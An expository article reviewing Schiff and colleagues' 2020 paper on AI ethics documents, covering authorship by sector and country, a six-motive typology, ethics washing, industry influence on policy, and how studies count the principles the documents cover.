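# Schiff, Biddle, Borenstein and Laas's 2020 overview of AI ethics documents

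## The 2020 paper, its 88 documents and who wrote them

AI ethics documents state how an organisation thinks people should develop or use artificial intelligence (AI). They may be codes, sets of principles, guidelines, frameworks or policy strategies. Governments, companies, professional associations and advocacy groups write them. Unlike academic articles on the same subject, they usually give the organisation's official position.

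In *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?*, Schiff, Biddle and colleagues (2020) examined 88 AI ethics documents, which vary a good deal in form. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, for example, are a two-page list that came out of an international workshop. *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineering association IEEE, has 294 pages on matters such as human rights, well-being and the misuse of AI. India's 2018 national AI strategy is a 115-page government plan, of which ethics is one part.

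Most of these texts are not codes of ethics in the strict sense. A strict code sets standards for the members of one profession or organisation, as a medical association's code does for physicians, and members can use it to settle disputes about proper conduct. In *Global AI Ethics Documents*, Schiff, Laas and colleagues (2022) found that many AI ethics documents have no definite audience and name areas of concern without setting rules. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) gathered 84 documents at about the same time and counted 13 that specify no audience and 27 that address several groups.

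Of the AI ethics documents that Jobin and colleagues collected, 88 per cent came out after 2016. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) later assembled 200 documents, 129 of them from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018. Part of the reason for this surge is that faster processors and huge stores of online data made deep neural networks practical in the 2010s. Investment followed, and so did worries about lost jobs, surveillance by facial recognition, and biased software deciding who gets a loan.

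Corrêa and colleagues also point to scandals as likely triggers, though they do not test this. In 2016 journalists reported that COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, wrongly rated Black people as high-risk almost twice as often as white people. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a person, and the public learned that Cambridge Analytica had used personal data without consent to target political advertising. Another reason Corrêa and colleagues give is that the industry saw that civil society was demanding regulation and quickly proposed its own rules.

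### A progress report

Daniel Schiff, Justin Biddle, Jason Borenstein and Kelly Laas wrote the 2020 paper. They describe themselves as a policy scholar, two philosophers and an ethics-code librarian. Schiff, Biddle and Borenstein worked at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta. Laas, the librarian, worked at a centre for the study of professional ethics at the Illinois Institute of Technology in Chicago. The four presented the paper in New York in February 2020, at a conference on AI, ethics and society run by two computing associations.

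In the six-page paper, Schiff, Biddle, Borenstein and Laas ask who is creating AI ethics documents, why they are creating them, and how the documents might affect the way the world governs AI.

When the 2020 paper was written, two coders were still reading each document against a list of about 25 ethics topics and 15 policy sectors, so the paper contains no counts of topics. It describes who wrote the documents, lists six possible motives for writing them, and offers some hypotheses about which documents are likely to succeed. A year later, Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021) published the finished coding, by then covering 112 documents, in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, which compares the topics that different kinds of organisation cover. In the 2022 chapter the team returned to motives and success, and compared AI ethics documents with the statements that scientists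 and governments had issued on gene editing.

### Governments, companies and NGOs

The sample covers documents from 2016 to July 2019 that are available in English. The authors sort them by who wrote them: the public sector (governments and intergovernmental bodies), the private sector (mostly for-profit companies), and the NGO sector, a broad class that includes professional, academic, advocacy and mixed groups. Each sector's share of the sample changed as the project went on.

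| Sector | 2020 paper | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 50 (57%) | 54 (48%) |
| Private | 20 (23%) | 26 (23%) |
| NGO | 18 (20%) | 32 (29%) |

Both samples cover the same period, so the change reflects searching and screening rather than new publishing. It affects one of the paper's few numerical findings. Governments wrote more than half of the documents in the 2020 sample. In the later sample, which has 24 more, they wrote slightly less than half, and NGOs overtook companies.

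Other collections have a different balance. Jobin and colleagues found 26 documents from public bodies and 23 from companies and their alliances, and Corrêa and colleagues attributed 24 per cent of theirs to each group. The answer to the 2020 paper's first heading, "Who is leading the charge?", depends on which documents a researcher counts. Schiff and his co-authors included general AI strategies with a substantial discussion of ethics, most of which governments write. They excluded texts on a single technology such as self-driving cars, while Jobin and colleagues included a German government report on automated driving.

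The governments in the 2020 sample are mainly European and North American, along with Japan, Australia and New Zealand. China, India and Mexico are the main exceptions. European Union institutions, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy economies), the G7 and the G20 had also published documents. Schiff and colleagues name other countries that were active in AI, including Singapore, South Korea, Qatar and Tunisia, though some had only begun to take part in the discussion and not all had written a policy.

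The companies are mostly large technology multinationals, such as Microsoft, Google, IBM, Intel, Sony, SAP, Baidu and Tencent. They write about standards for their developers, internal arrangements such as advisory boards, and regulation. They sometimes recommend that the industry regulate itself and warn governments against acting too early. Schiff and colleagues worry that such advice could narrow the options that governments consider, for instance on antitrust or privacy law. Smaller firms have less chance to challenge this advice. A few multinationals hold the data and the platforms, and the House of Lords committee on AI noted in 2018 that start-ups, and even other large companies, may lack access to them.

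The NGO group is the most mixed. It includes learned and professional societies such as IEEE, the Royal Society and the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, advocacy groups such as the Future of Life Institute, and collaborations such as the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI. Some NGO documents grew out of dozens of events with hundreds of participants from different countries and professions. But NGOs can only appeal to the organisations that build AI or make law. Some of their documents are also abstract, with no plan for putting the principles into practice and no clear audience. Still, many national strategies cite NGO documents, and some governments have invited NGO experts to testify.

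In the 2021 study, coders scored each document as closed, semi-open or participatory, depending on how many people and organisations helped produce it. About three-quarters of public-sector documents came from semi-open or participatory processes, and the NGO results were similar. About three-quarters of company documents came from closed processes. Schiff and colleagues relied on each document's own account of how it was made, so they may have missed some consultations. The scale also doesn't measure where participants live, so a document could be scored as participatory even if a government consulted only its own citizens.

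### The argument about representation

Schiff, Biddle, Borenstein and Laas were uneasy that wealthy countries and large multinationals write most of the documents. They reasoned that the documents' writers see AI through their own economies and interests, and that writers in a rich service economy think first of healthcare, education, entertainment and finance. Topics that matter more in poorer countries, such as agriculture, tourism and basic infrastructure, therefore get less attention, and in time less research and investment. AI policy may then widen the gap between rich and poor countries, whatever the documents say about fairness.

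Schiff and colleagues' two clearest cases come from documents about the countries at risk. India's strategy contains a warning that customer-service and technical-support workers may lose their jobs as companies automate the work and bring it back to richer countries. Mexico's document contains the same warning about factory workers. In both cases, workers in one country lose wages as productivity rises in another, and a strategy that covers only the second country's labour market will leave out those losses.

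They also worry that competition for skilled researchers draws talent away from developing countries. Telehealth and tutoring software could lead a poor country to invest less in its own clinics and schools, and so give up a better path of development for a quick improvement. In the 2022 chapter they add that a government trying to reduce inequality at home may choose investments that increase it abroad.

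The claim about authorship is the easiest to check. One objection is that people who search in English will mostly find documents from English-speaking countries, and the authors concede in the 2021 study that their language rule may leave some regions under-represented. Other collections only partly answer this objection. Jobin and colleagues found that the United States (20 documents) and the United Kingdom (14) together accounted for two-fifths of their 84 documents, and that no African or South American country had issued one independently of an international body. But they used English search terms and read English, German, French, Italian and Greek. Without Spanish or Portuguese, they were unlikely to find much from South America.

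Corrêa and colleagues provide better evidence on this point. Most of the team worked in Porto Alegre, Brazil, and they read Spanish and Portuguese as well as English, French and German. Their 200 documents came from 37 countries. Latin America's total rose to seven documents, or 3.5 per cent, and Africa had one. The United States had 58, the United Kingdom 24 and Germany 20. So language explains part of the imbalance, but most of it remains when more languages are included.

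There are two reasons not to treat this as settled. First, the collections are not independent. Jobin and colleagues began with four existing web lists, Corrêa and colleagues began with two online inventories, and Schiff's team checked its list against Jobin's. All of them searched further, but a document missing from the early lists had a fair chance of being missed again. Second, a count of guidelines is a poor measure of who is thinking about the ethics of AI. China supplied only 11 of the 200 documents, although its researchers published about 102,000 AI papers in 2019, against about 74,000 from the United States. Corrêa and colleagues also note that 17 of the African Union's 55 member states had laws on data protection and privacy, and that Mauritius had its own AI strategy. They believe the discussion exists in Africa, but in forms their search was not designed to find.

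It is much less clear whether authors in rich countries produce content that reflects rich-country concerns, because Schiff and his coauthors never tested this. They had much of the data they needed. For the 2021 study, they recorded each document's location and coded it for 17 policy sectors, which might have revealed neglect of farming or tourism. But they compared topics only across the public, private and NGO sectors, and left the policy-sector results out of the article. A comparison by region would have been hard anyway, since most of the 25 countries in the sample are wealthy or powerful, and the result would have depended entirely on the few others.

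Some indirect evidence supports their view. The 2021 study showed that the type of organisation influences what a document covers, with governments focusing on growth and employment and companies on problems that engineers can fix. Nationality might well have a similar influence. The Indian and Mexican warnings fit this too, since the documents that raise the fear of losing jobs to richer countries are about countries that stand to lose them.

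Corrêa and colleagues give another example, taken from an earlier comparison by Fjeld and colleagues. A 2018 Chinese white paper on AI standards allows that AI may gather more information about people than they have agreed to share, while India's strategy stresses making the public aware enough to give real consent. The two governments clearly mean different things by privacy. But both countries are emerging economies, so the example is not evidence of a difference between rich and poor countries.

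The step from neglect to inequality is the most speculative, and Schiff and colleagues present it as a risk. Wealth could explain both rich countries' dominance of the documents and the inequality. UN Geneva (2025) reported that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, account for 40 per cent of the world's private spending on research and development. Computing capacity is also unevenly distributed. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, lists 44 state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in Europe and Central Asia by 2025, eight in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in South Asia. Investment on this scale depends on markets, talent and public budgets, and would probably be just as concentrated without any ethics documents. Rich countries' dominance of the documents may therefore result from the inequality that Schiff and colleagues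 fear, and contribute little to it.

### The map of authors since 2020

Support for AI ethics documents has spread to more countries since the paper appeared. In November 2021 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, report that 193 countries support it and describe it as the only international AI document based on a consensus of all recognised countries. The OECD's recommendation has 46 adherents. Eighteen countries and the European Union have signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but none had ratified it by March 2026. UNESCO's text is not legally binding, and member states apply it voluntarily. It weakens the complaint that poorer countries have no say, but agreeing to a text is a smaller role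 than writing one, and the 2020 paper was concerned with who wrote the documents.

UNESCO's Recommendation is also left out of a widely repeated count of countries absent from AI governance. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, found that 118 countries are party to none of seven initiatives: the OECD and G20 principles, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, the G7's Hiroshima Process, the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and the Council of Europe's convention. Members of the G7 drove most of these. UN Geneva reported the finding more broadly, saying that the 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, are missing from discussions of global AI governance "altogether". The count is good evidence that a small group of rich states sets the agenda in the forums it created, but it does little to show that other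 countries are absent from all such discussions.

UNCTAD also updates Schiff and colleagues' examples of issues that could be overlooked, which were agriculture, tourism and infrastructure. Its report lists the environmental damage from mining for AI hardware, poor working conditions in the factories that make it, and the effects of data work on vulnerable areas. These harms arise in making AI, in countries with little say over how others govern it. But UNCTAD, too, writes that these countries' absence "may" keep such issues off the agenda, and does not measure whether it has.

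National strategies have spread fastest where they were once rare. According to Stanford HAI, emerging economies adopted more than half of the new strategies of 2024. Recent adopters include Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Costa Rica and Jamaica, and South Africa is preparing a strategy. Still, many African countries have no formal strategy, and eTrade for all, citing UNCTAD, reports that fewer than a third of developing countries have one. These figures count published strategies, whether or not governments have carried them out.

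More countries having a document does not necessarily mean there are more independent points of view. Stanford HAI attributes part of the growth to technical assistance and to governments borrowing policies from one another. Authorship can also be unclear. Schiff and colleagues quote a 2018 document as Mexico's strategy, but its publishers were the British Embassy in Mexico, the consultancy Oxford Insights and an organisation called C Minds. Eight years later, Stanford HAI still lists Mexico's national strategy as under development.

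## Six motives for writing an AI ethics document

An organisation can have several reasons for publishing an AI ethics document, and it may not admit to all of them. Schiff and colleagues (2020) sort the possible reasons into six motives, in three pairs. They drew up the list by reading and discussing the documents, and they call it a first effort. The names of the pairs below come from the 2022 chapter.

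| Pair | Motive | What the organisation wants |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Social responsibility | To benefit society and reduce the risk of harm |
| Goals | Competitive advantage | To gain an economic or political edge over others |
| Strategies | Strategic planning | To guide change inside the organisation |
| Strategies | Strategic intervention | To change the law, the market or the debate outside it |
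| Signals | Signaling social responsibility | To look responsible, whether or not it is |
| Signals | Signaling leadership | To look like a leader in AI, whether or not it is |

### Goals, strategies and signals

An organisation motivated by social responsibility wants AI to benefit society at large. Schiff and colleagues' examples are IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* and the OECD's AI principles, which call for inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. An organisation that seeks competitive advantage wants to do better than its rivals. In its 2017 AI plan, China's State Council called AI "the new focus of international competition", and Malta's government said it was pursuing "strategic competitive advantage in the global economy". A government can have both motives, for example if it wants to beat its rivals and spend the proceeds on hospitals.

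Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, found both economic and social goals in a separate set of 49 AI policy documents from the European Union and the United States. The two goals appear side by side with little discussion of whether they conflict, although Ulnicane had expected an open dispute between them. A reader of such a document can't tell which goal a government would put first if it had to choose.

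An organisation whose motive is strategic planning uses the document to change itself, for instance by working ethics into its research or rethinking how it deals with the public. The US government's 2016 research plan recommends that officials develop a framework for carrying out the plan. Qatar's government called its strategy a blueprint and promised recommendations for action.

When the motive is strategic intervention, an organisation uses the document to change its surroundings. A company may publish voluntary standards so that legislators see less need for strict ones. It may also try to steer the debate by writing much more about growth than about inequality. Schiff and colleagues' main example is Microsoft's *The Future Computed* (2018), a short book in which the company advises governments to be patient about regulating AI.

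The 2020 paper introduces planning and intervention as target audiences, internal and external, though Schiff and colleagues also call them strategies a few paragraphs later. In their 2022 chapter they call them strategies throughout, which is clearer because an audience is not a reason for writing a document. A company addresses legislators to get something from them, so a reader who has identified an intervention still has to work out its purpose.

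An organisation signals social responsibility when it wants others to see it as responsible. A company that has accepted outside scrutiny or lower profits can reasonably want credit for it, and its example may encourage others. A good reputation also helps to prevent boycotts and sell products. But a company can send the same signal to cover up inaction or harm, which is called ethics washing. Schiff and colleagues did not attribute the signalling motive to any particular organisation in 2020, but in the 2022 chapter they mention that critics had accused Google, among others, of ethics washing. One complaint was that Google's AI ethics board allegedly had no real power of veto. Google quickly abandoned the board after public criticism of its membership.

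Another motive is to signal leadership, which governments do openly. Mexico's 2018 document contains a boast about being the first Latin American nation "to join this elite club" of countries with an AI strategy. India's planners listed five governments that had already published AI strategies and concluded that India had to "take the plunge" to establish a leadership role. Malta's government called the country "the Ultimate AI launchpad". The motive matters most to countries and organisations not yet seen as leaders.

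Schiff and colleagues treat the three pairs as independent, so knowing an organisation's strategy does not reveal its goal. A company that asks legislators to wait before regulating AI may expect to make more money in the meantime, or it may believe that a hasty law would do harm, or both. Its letter to the legislators could be the same in each case.

The motives are defined as independent, but some may well occur together in practice, and even their definitions overlap a little. In the 2022 chapter, signaling leadership includes wanting to appear to have "a particular sort of competitive advantage", and the organisations that do it are often seeking investment or a part in decision-making. Signaling, like strategy, can therefore be a means to a goal, and the typology might be more accurate as a list of two goals and four ways of pursuing them.

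### *The Future Computed* as a test case

Microsoft's book shows how much a reader can learn about motives from a text alone. Brad Smith, the company's president and chief legal officer, and Harry Shum, who headed its AI research, wrote the foreword.

The best evidence is for strategic intervention. Smith and Shum expect the technology to mature first, then people to agree on principles, then developers to work out best practices, and then governments to write rules. They expect this to take more than a couple of years but almost certainly less than two decades. Microsoft also wants ordinary negligence law to cover injuries that AI causes, and it thinks existing competition law can probably deal with worries that a few firms hold too much data. These are recommendations to governments, so Microsoft's wish to influence them is explicit.

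The 2020 paper quotes only Smith and Shum's advice to wait. But they also call the idea that ethical principles and best practices are enough "unrealistic and even misguided", and write that society will need "a new generation of laws". The 2022 chapter notes that Microsoft considers regulation important, but offers the book as an example of how firms may block regulation by promising to regulate themselves. The book supports a milder reading, in which Microsoft accepted that laws would come and wanted a say in their timing and content.

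Microsoft describes itself as a leader in techniques for protecting privacy, and its research arm as one of the world's premier research organisations, with more than 22,000 published papers.

The book also contains some evidence of strategic planning. It introduces AETHER, a new committee of senior engineering, research, consulting and legal staff that works on internal policies. But the committee already existed when the book came out, so the book may have reported Microsoft's plans rather than guided them. Finding out whether staff used the book would take evidence from inside the company.

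For the motive of competitive advantage, Schiff and colleagues cite a passage in which Smith and Shum predict that the companies and countries that embrace AI quickly "will fare best". Read literally, the passage is advice about other people's advantage, but readers can easily infer Microsoft's own motive from the fact that it sells AI services to those companies and countries.

It is much harder to tell social responsibility from the wish to appear responsible. Microsoft lists six principles, from fairness to accountability, and explains some of the risks in detail. One example is a system meant to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. It learned from past records that patients with asthma were less likely to die, so it might have recommended against admitting them. They had survived more often because doctors treated them faster. Somebody at Microsoft had clearly thought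 about how AI can hurt people, but a company that cared only about its image could have paid someone to write the same passage.

In Axios' *Microsoft tries to write the book on AI* (2018), Smith said that the tech sector had been discussing these questions and that Microsoft wanted to broaden the dialogue. This additional stated motive fits both a public service and a campaign to influence the debate, so it doesn't settle which one Microsoft intended.

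### Ethics washing and the limits of the typology

Schiff and colleagues offer the typology as an alternative to classing AI ethics documents as either sincere or disingenuous. Ben Wagner had raised the suspicion of insincerity in the title of a 2018 essay, *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. Thilo Hagendorff went further in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), writing that in AI "ethical considerations are mainly used for public relations purposes". Schiff and colleagues object that Hagendorff's source, Paula Boddington, had written only of "a danger" that codes of ethics might serve no purpose beyond public relations. Elettra Bietti warned in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that critics tired of corporate ethics may make the opposite mistake and dismiss ethics altogether.

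The typology covers ethics washing, in which an organisation signals responsibility but does not act on it. It also covers a company that does real work on safety and wants its customers to know. A simpler choice between sincerity and publicity works poorly for that company, because its document is both sincere and good publicity.

But the typology does not help anyone tell these companies apart. Schiff and colleagues admit they have no systematic method for inferring motives. An organisation's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Different divisions of a government or a large company may want different things, and even the people who write a document may not be sure of their reasons.

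The mixed authorship of Mexico's document also makes it hard to tell whose motives it reflects. Apolitical, a website for public servants, names the Mexican and British governments as the clients, but Malta Business Weekly names only the British Embassy. The pride in joining an elite club could belong to Mexican officials, British diplomats or the consultants who worked on the report.

It is also hard to think of evidence that would refute the six-motive scheme. Each motive can be present or absent regardless of the others, which allows 63 combinations of at least one motive, and one of them would probably fit whatever a researcher discovered about an organisation's reasons. A modest test would be to ask two people to assign motives to the same documents separately and see how often they agree. Schiff's team used two coders for ethics topics but not for motives.

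In the 2022 chapter, Schiff and colleagues suggest thinking of the motives as ideal types, a term from the sociologist Max Weber. An ideal type is a deliberately simplified picture, like the economist's perfectly competitive market. Analysts don't expect to find a pure example, but use the picture to see how a real case departs from it. A document with mixed motives is therefore not evidence against the typology. This is a fair answer, but it reduces the typology to a set of questions to ask about a document, which have to be answered from other sources. Schiff and colleagues also write that they believe the six motives are at work in the organisations that produce these documents, which is a factual claim and needs evidence.

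### How researchers could find out

Heymans and Heyman (2024), in *Identifying stakeholder motivations in normative AI governance*, looked for methods that could supply such evidence. They complain that Hagendorff and others have alleged political motives without a robust method for showing, beyond the guidelines themselves, that the motives exist. They did a scoping review, which maps the existing research in a field, by searching four academic databases and using three AI research tools, with search terms such as "stakeholder motivations" and "hidden agendas". The final set had 27 studies, many of them about other subjects, including homeless shelters and Polish schools.

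Some of the methods Heymans and Heyman collected are for analyzing texts. In content analysis, researchers label passages and count them. One team did this with interview transcripts and Dutch reports on youth policy to rank the values behind the policy. Discourse analysts study how a text frames a problem and what it takes for granted. Other methods use interviews, surveys or a combination of sources. Heymans and Heyman see the most promise in ethnography, in which a researcher spends time among the people who make a policy and watches them do it. They also recommend a framework by the political scientist Allan McConnell, who asks who is hiding what, from whom, and how.

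The review is more useful for listing methods than for choosing between them. Heymans and Heyman leave the question of whether the methods suit AI policy to later research. They found only one study that had used ethnography to uncover hidden agendas, and it examined a computer system in mental health care. Access would also be a problem, because a company that wrote its principles purely for show has little reason to let an ethnographer into its meetings.

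New work on company documents still relies mostly on the texts. In *Metadata-Conditioned Moral Grammars*, a project report from September 2026, Lee builds on all three of the Schiff team's publications and outlines a study of documents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. With help from language models, Lee plans to record whether each sentence assigns responsibility to the company, its developers, its users or the AI system. Lee will also look for passive constructions and hedges that blur responsibility. The report contains no results yet. The approach avoids part of the problem of motives, because researchers can observe how a company assigns responsibility in its documents without knowing why it does so.

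### What companies do besides publishing documents

Strategic intervention is the easiest motive to check from outside, because attempts to influence governments have witnesses and leave records. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked in the United States, in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

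Agenda-setting, or influencing which issues policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and management of the information that reaches officials in nine. Most of the experts feared this would lead to weak regulation or none. They gave examples from the European Union's AI Act, where companies had pushed for a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher threshold for counting a model as advanced. Wei and colleagues also cite a count in which the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 per cent from 2022 to 2023. Industry had hired 85 per cent of them.

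This is good evidence that companies intervene, and makes it more plausible that they write documents for the same purpose. It is weaker evidence of their goals. The experts' explanations included profit, light regulation, legal certainty, the freedom to do research and the wish "to look good", which cover much of the typology. But the researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI, so these are outsiders' opinions. Showing people a list of methods may also have influenced which ones they named. Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured US policy, in the sense of bending it to private ends against the public interest.

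Later studies differ on how strong the influence is. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) regard it as a threat to the rule of law. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that they identified 27 patterns of corporate capture by analysing news articles about large AI events, and compares the methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles are a reasonable source for such patterns, but they include only what journalists noticed and thought worth reporting.

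Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 comments that companies, universities, advocacy groups and others had sent to US agencies in 40 consultations on AI. After controlling for comment length, they found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. These results don't fit the theory that companies gain control of regulation by burying officials in technical material. Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably wouldn't capture the process through public comments alone. Their data do not cover private meetings with officials, where a company can make its case without citing anything.

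## Which topics the documents cover and neglect

Several research groups had counted the principles in AI ethics documents before Schiff's team finished its own coding. In the best known of these studies, Jobin and colleagues sorted the contents of 84 documents into eleven principles. Transparency appears in 73 of the documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The other six each appear in fewer than half: beneficence (doing good) in 41, freedom and autonomy in 34, trust in 28, sustainability in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6.

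Each principle covers a group of related terms, so documents counted under the same principle can disagree a good deal. Justice and fairness, for instance, includes bias, diversity, access to AI and the right to challenge a decision. A company that promises to test its software for bias and a trade union that wants the gains from AI to be shared would both count towards the 68.

Organisations that use the same term may also call for different actions. To make AI transparent, some want developers to publish source code, and others want them to disclose a system's limitations or how much was invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profit groups mostly propose audits, while companies mostly propose technical solutions. Some organisations hold developers responsible for what AI does, and others name designers, institutions or the industry. Corrêa and colleagues found similar differences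 over fairness. In one New Zealand document it means that AI does no unjust harm, a standard a developer could meet by doing nothing, while in an Internet Society paper it requires AI to create economic opportunities for everyone.

The principles can also conflict. Developers may need larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, but people with more control over their data may decline to share it. Jobin and colleagues found it unclear which principle should take priority in such cases, or who should decide.

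### Other ways of counting

How much agreement researchers find depends partly on how broad their categories are. In *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020) grouped 47 principles from 36 documents into eight themes. One theme, fairness and non-discrimination, appeared in every document.

Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, also started with 47 principles, by coincidence, but took them from only six well-known documents and reduced them to five. Four are standard in medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. The fifth, explicability, requires that people can understand how an AI system works and know who is responsible for it. Floridi and Cowls call the overlap between the documents "impressive and reassuring". But they put privacy, a principle in five of the six documents, under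 non-maleficence, and sustainability under beneficence. Categories this broad could hold almost any principle, so fitting all 47 into them isn't strong evidence that the documents agree.

Hagendorff (2019), in the preprint of *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, checked 21 guidelines for 22 issues. An issue normally counted only if the guideline had at least a paragraph on it. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 guidelines. Hagendorff noticed that the most frequent issues were those for which engineers had developed, or could develop, technical fixes.

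| Study | Documents | Categories | Among the leading categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Cowls | 6 | 5 principles | Not ranked |
| Hagendorff | 21 | 22 issues | Privacy, accountability, fairness |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 8 themes | Fairness, privacy, accountability |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 11 principles | Transparency, fairness, non-maleficence |
| Schiff and colleagues (2021 study) | 112 | 25 topics | Social responsibility, transparency, fairness |
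| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 17 principles | Transparency, reliability, fairness |

### How Schiff's team scored 25 topics

In their 2021 study, Schiff and colleagues looked for differences that a short list of principles might hide. They collected 224 candidate documents and kept 112. Two coders independently checked that each one dealt with both AI and ethics.

The team developed its 25 topics by reading a few documents, trying out a list on them and revising it. The longer list separates ideas that other researchers combine. For example, bias and inequality are two topics because they are often discussed separately in AI ethics documents. A bank could remove the bias from its lending software without reducing inequality between neighbourhoods.

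Coders gave each topic 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was minor and 2 if it was substantive. A topic counted as substantive if it had its own section or principle, or if the document's writers did at least two of three things: define it, explain why it matters, and recommend what to do about it. In a one-page code, a single clear sentence could earn a 2.

Daniel Schiff coded all 112 documents, and the other three team members took turns as second coder. The two coders for each document worked separately, then met to settle their differences, which took more than 40 hours in total. The full team decided any cases the pairs couldn't settle. This procedure should have caught most mistakes, though the team also removed, merged and renamed a few topics after coding began. Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues have put the data and codebook online in *AI Ethics Global Document Collection*, so other researchers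 can regroup the topics and see whether the results change.

The five topics with the highest average scores were social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability. All three sectors treated these as important. The six lowest-scoring topics were misinformation, psychological effects, cultural sensitivity, people's relationships with robots, AI's effects on how people deal with one another, and a combined topic of existential threats and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks.

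The sectors differed more on other topics. Governments gave more weight to economic growth and unemployment than NGOs did, and much more than companies did, but they didn't pay correspondingly more attention to inequality or human rights. Many governments accepted that automation would destroy some jobs, and proposed education and retraining rather than measures such as a stronger safety net. Schiff and colleagues conclude that critics who examine only companies' economic motives overlook the same motives in governments, which are usually more open about them.

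NGOs wrote more than companies about accountability, misuse, misinformation and explainability. They also wrote more than governments about bias, manipulation and cultural sensitivity.

Companies' own documents ranked social responsibility and trust especially high, along with bias, consent and transparency, but their scores on these topics were not usually higher than those of other sectors. Signaling might explain the emphasis on responsibility and trust. A simpler explanation for bias, consent and transparency is that customers complain about biased or confusing products, and engineers can work on those problems.

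Corrêa and colleagues also found that governments most often called for transparency (89.5 per cent of their documents), companies for reliability (87.5 per cent) and civil society groups for fairness (88.2 per cent). But all three principles are in the top five for the whole collection, and the sectors differ more sharply over topics such as unemployment and misinformation.

### Breadth and depth

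Schiff and colleagues also calculated two summary measures. Ethical breadth is the number of the 25 topics that a document mentions at all. Ethical depth is its average score over all 25, including the zeros.

| Sector | Average breadth | Average depth | Average length in pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 16.6 | 1.02 | 39 |
| NGO | 15.5 | 1.02 | 46 |
| Private | 12 | 0.76 | 14 |

Companies cover fewer topics. They also seem to treat them more superficially, but mostly because the team's depth score is an average over all 25 topics, including those a document omits. For example, a document with seven substantive topics, worth two points each, and five minor ones, worth one point each, has a breadth of 12 and earns 19 points. Dividing 19 by 25 gives a depth of 0.76, and both figures match the private sector's averages. Averaged over only the 12 topics it discusses, the same document scores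 1.58 out of a possible 2.

If the same company discussed 16.6 topics equally well, its depth would be about 1.05, slightly above the public sector's. Schiff and colleagues did a similar calculation with their real data, leaving out absent topics, and all three sectors averaged between about 1.5 and 1.63. They report this in a footnote, but suggest in the main text that companies' lower depth may convey "more superficial engagement". The footnote is the better guide, as companies wrote about fewer topics but in about as much depth.

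Length may explain some of the difference in breadth, since a 14-page document has less room for 25 topics than a 46-page one. But it can't explain all of it, because in Hagendorff's comparison the Asilomar principles cover 12 issues in 646 words, while a report on the malicious use of AI covers eight in about 34,000.

Hagendorff also found that industry guidelines were narrower, covering an average of 9.1 issues, compared with 10.5 for those from scientists. The gap is small partly because Hagendorff classed the engineering association IEEE as industry. The two versions of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* cover 14 and 18 issues, and without them the industry average drops to 6.8. Schiff's team counts professional associations as NGOs. With the IEEE documents excluded from industry, the two studies agree more closely that companies cover fewer issues.

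It is harder to establish why companies' documents cover less. In the 2021 study, documents that more people helped write tended to cover more topics in more depth. Perhaps outsiders raise issues that a company's own staff overlook. But companies mostly write their documents without outside input and also write short ones for customers, so any of these differences could explain the correlation. A better test would compare documents of similar length from one sector, written with and without outside input. Schiff and colleagues used simple regressions with one explanatory factor at a time, and they call the results inconclusive.

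### Consensus or difference?

The results of Schiff's team are compatible with those of Jobin and colleagues, who described a "global convergence" on five principles, although Schiff's team presented its study as a correction to the search for consensus. Both teams found that most organisations mention the same few principles. Jobin's team also found disagreement about what those principles mean, and Schiff's team found disagreement about which other topics deserve attention. A government and a charity, for example, can both promise to protect privacy but mean different things by it, or they can agree on its meaning but disagree about whether unemployment matters more.

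Schiff and colleagues didn't study how organisations define their terms, so their results neither confirm nor contradict what Jobin's team found about meaning. Their results also don't provide fully independent support for the five leading principles, because Schiff's team had searched Jobin's list for documents. The categories also overlap. Corrêa and colleagues based their first list of principles on earlier studies, which made them more likely to find the same ones.

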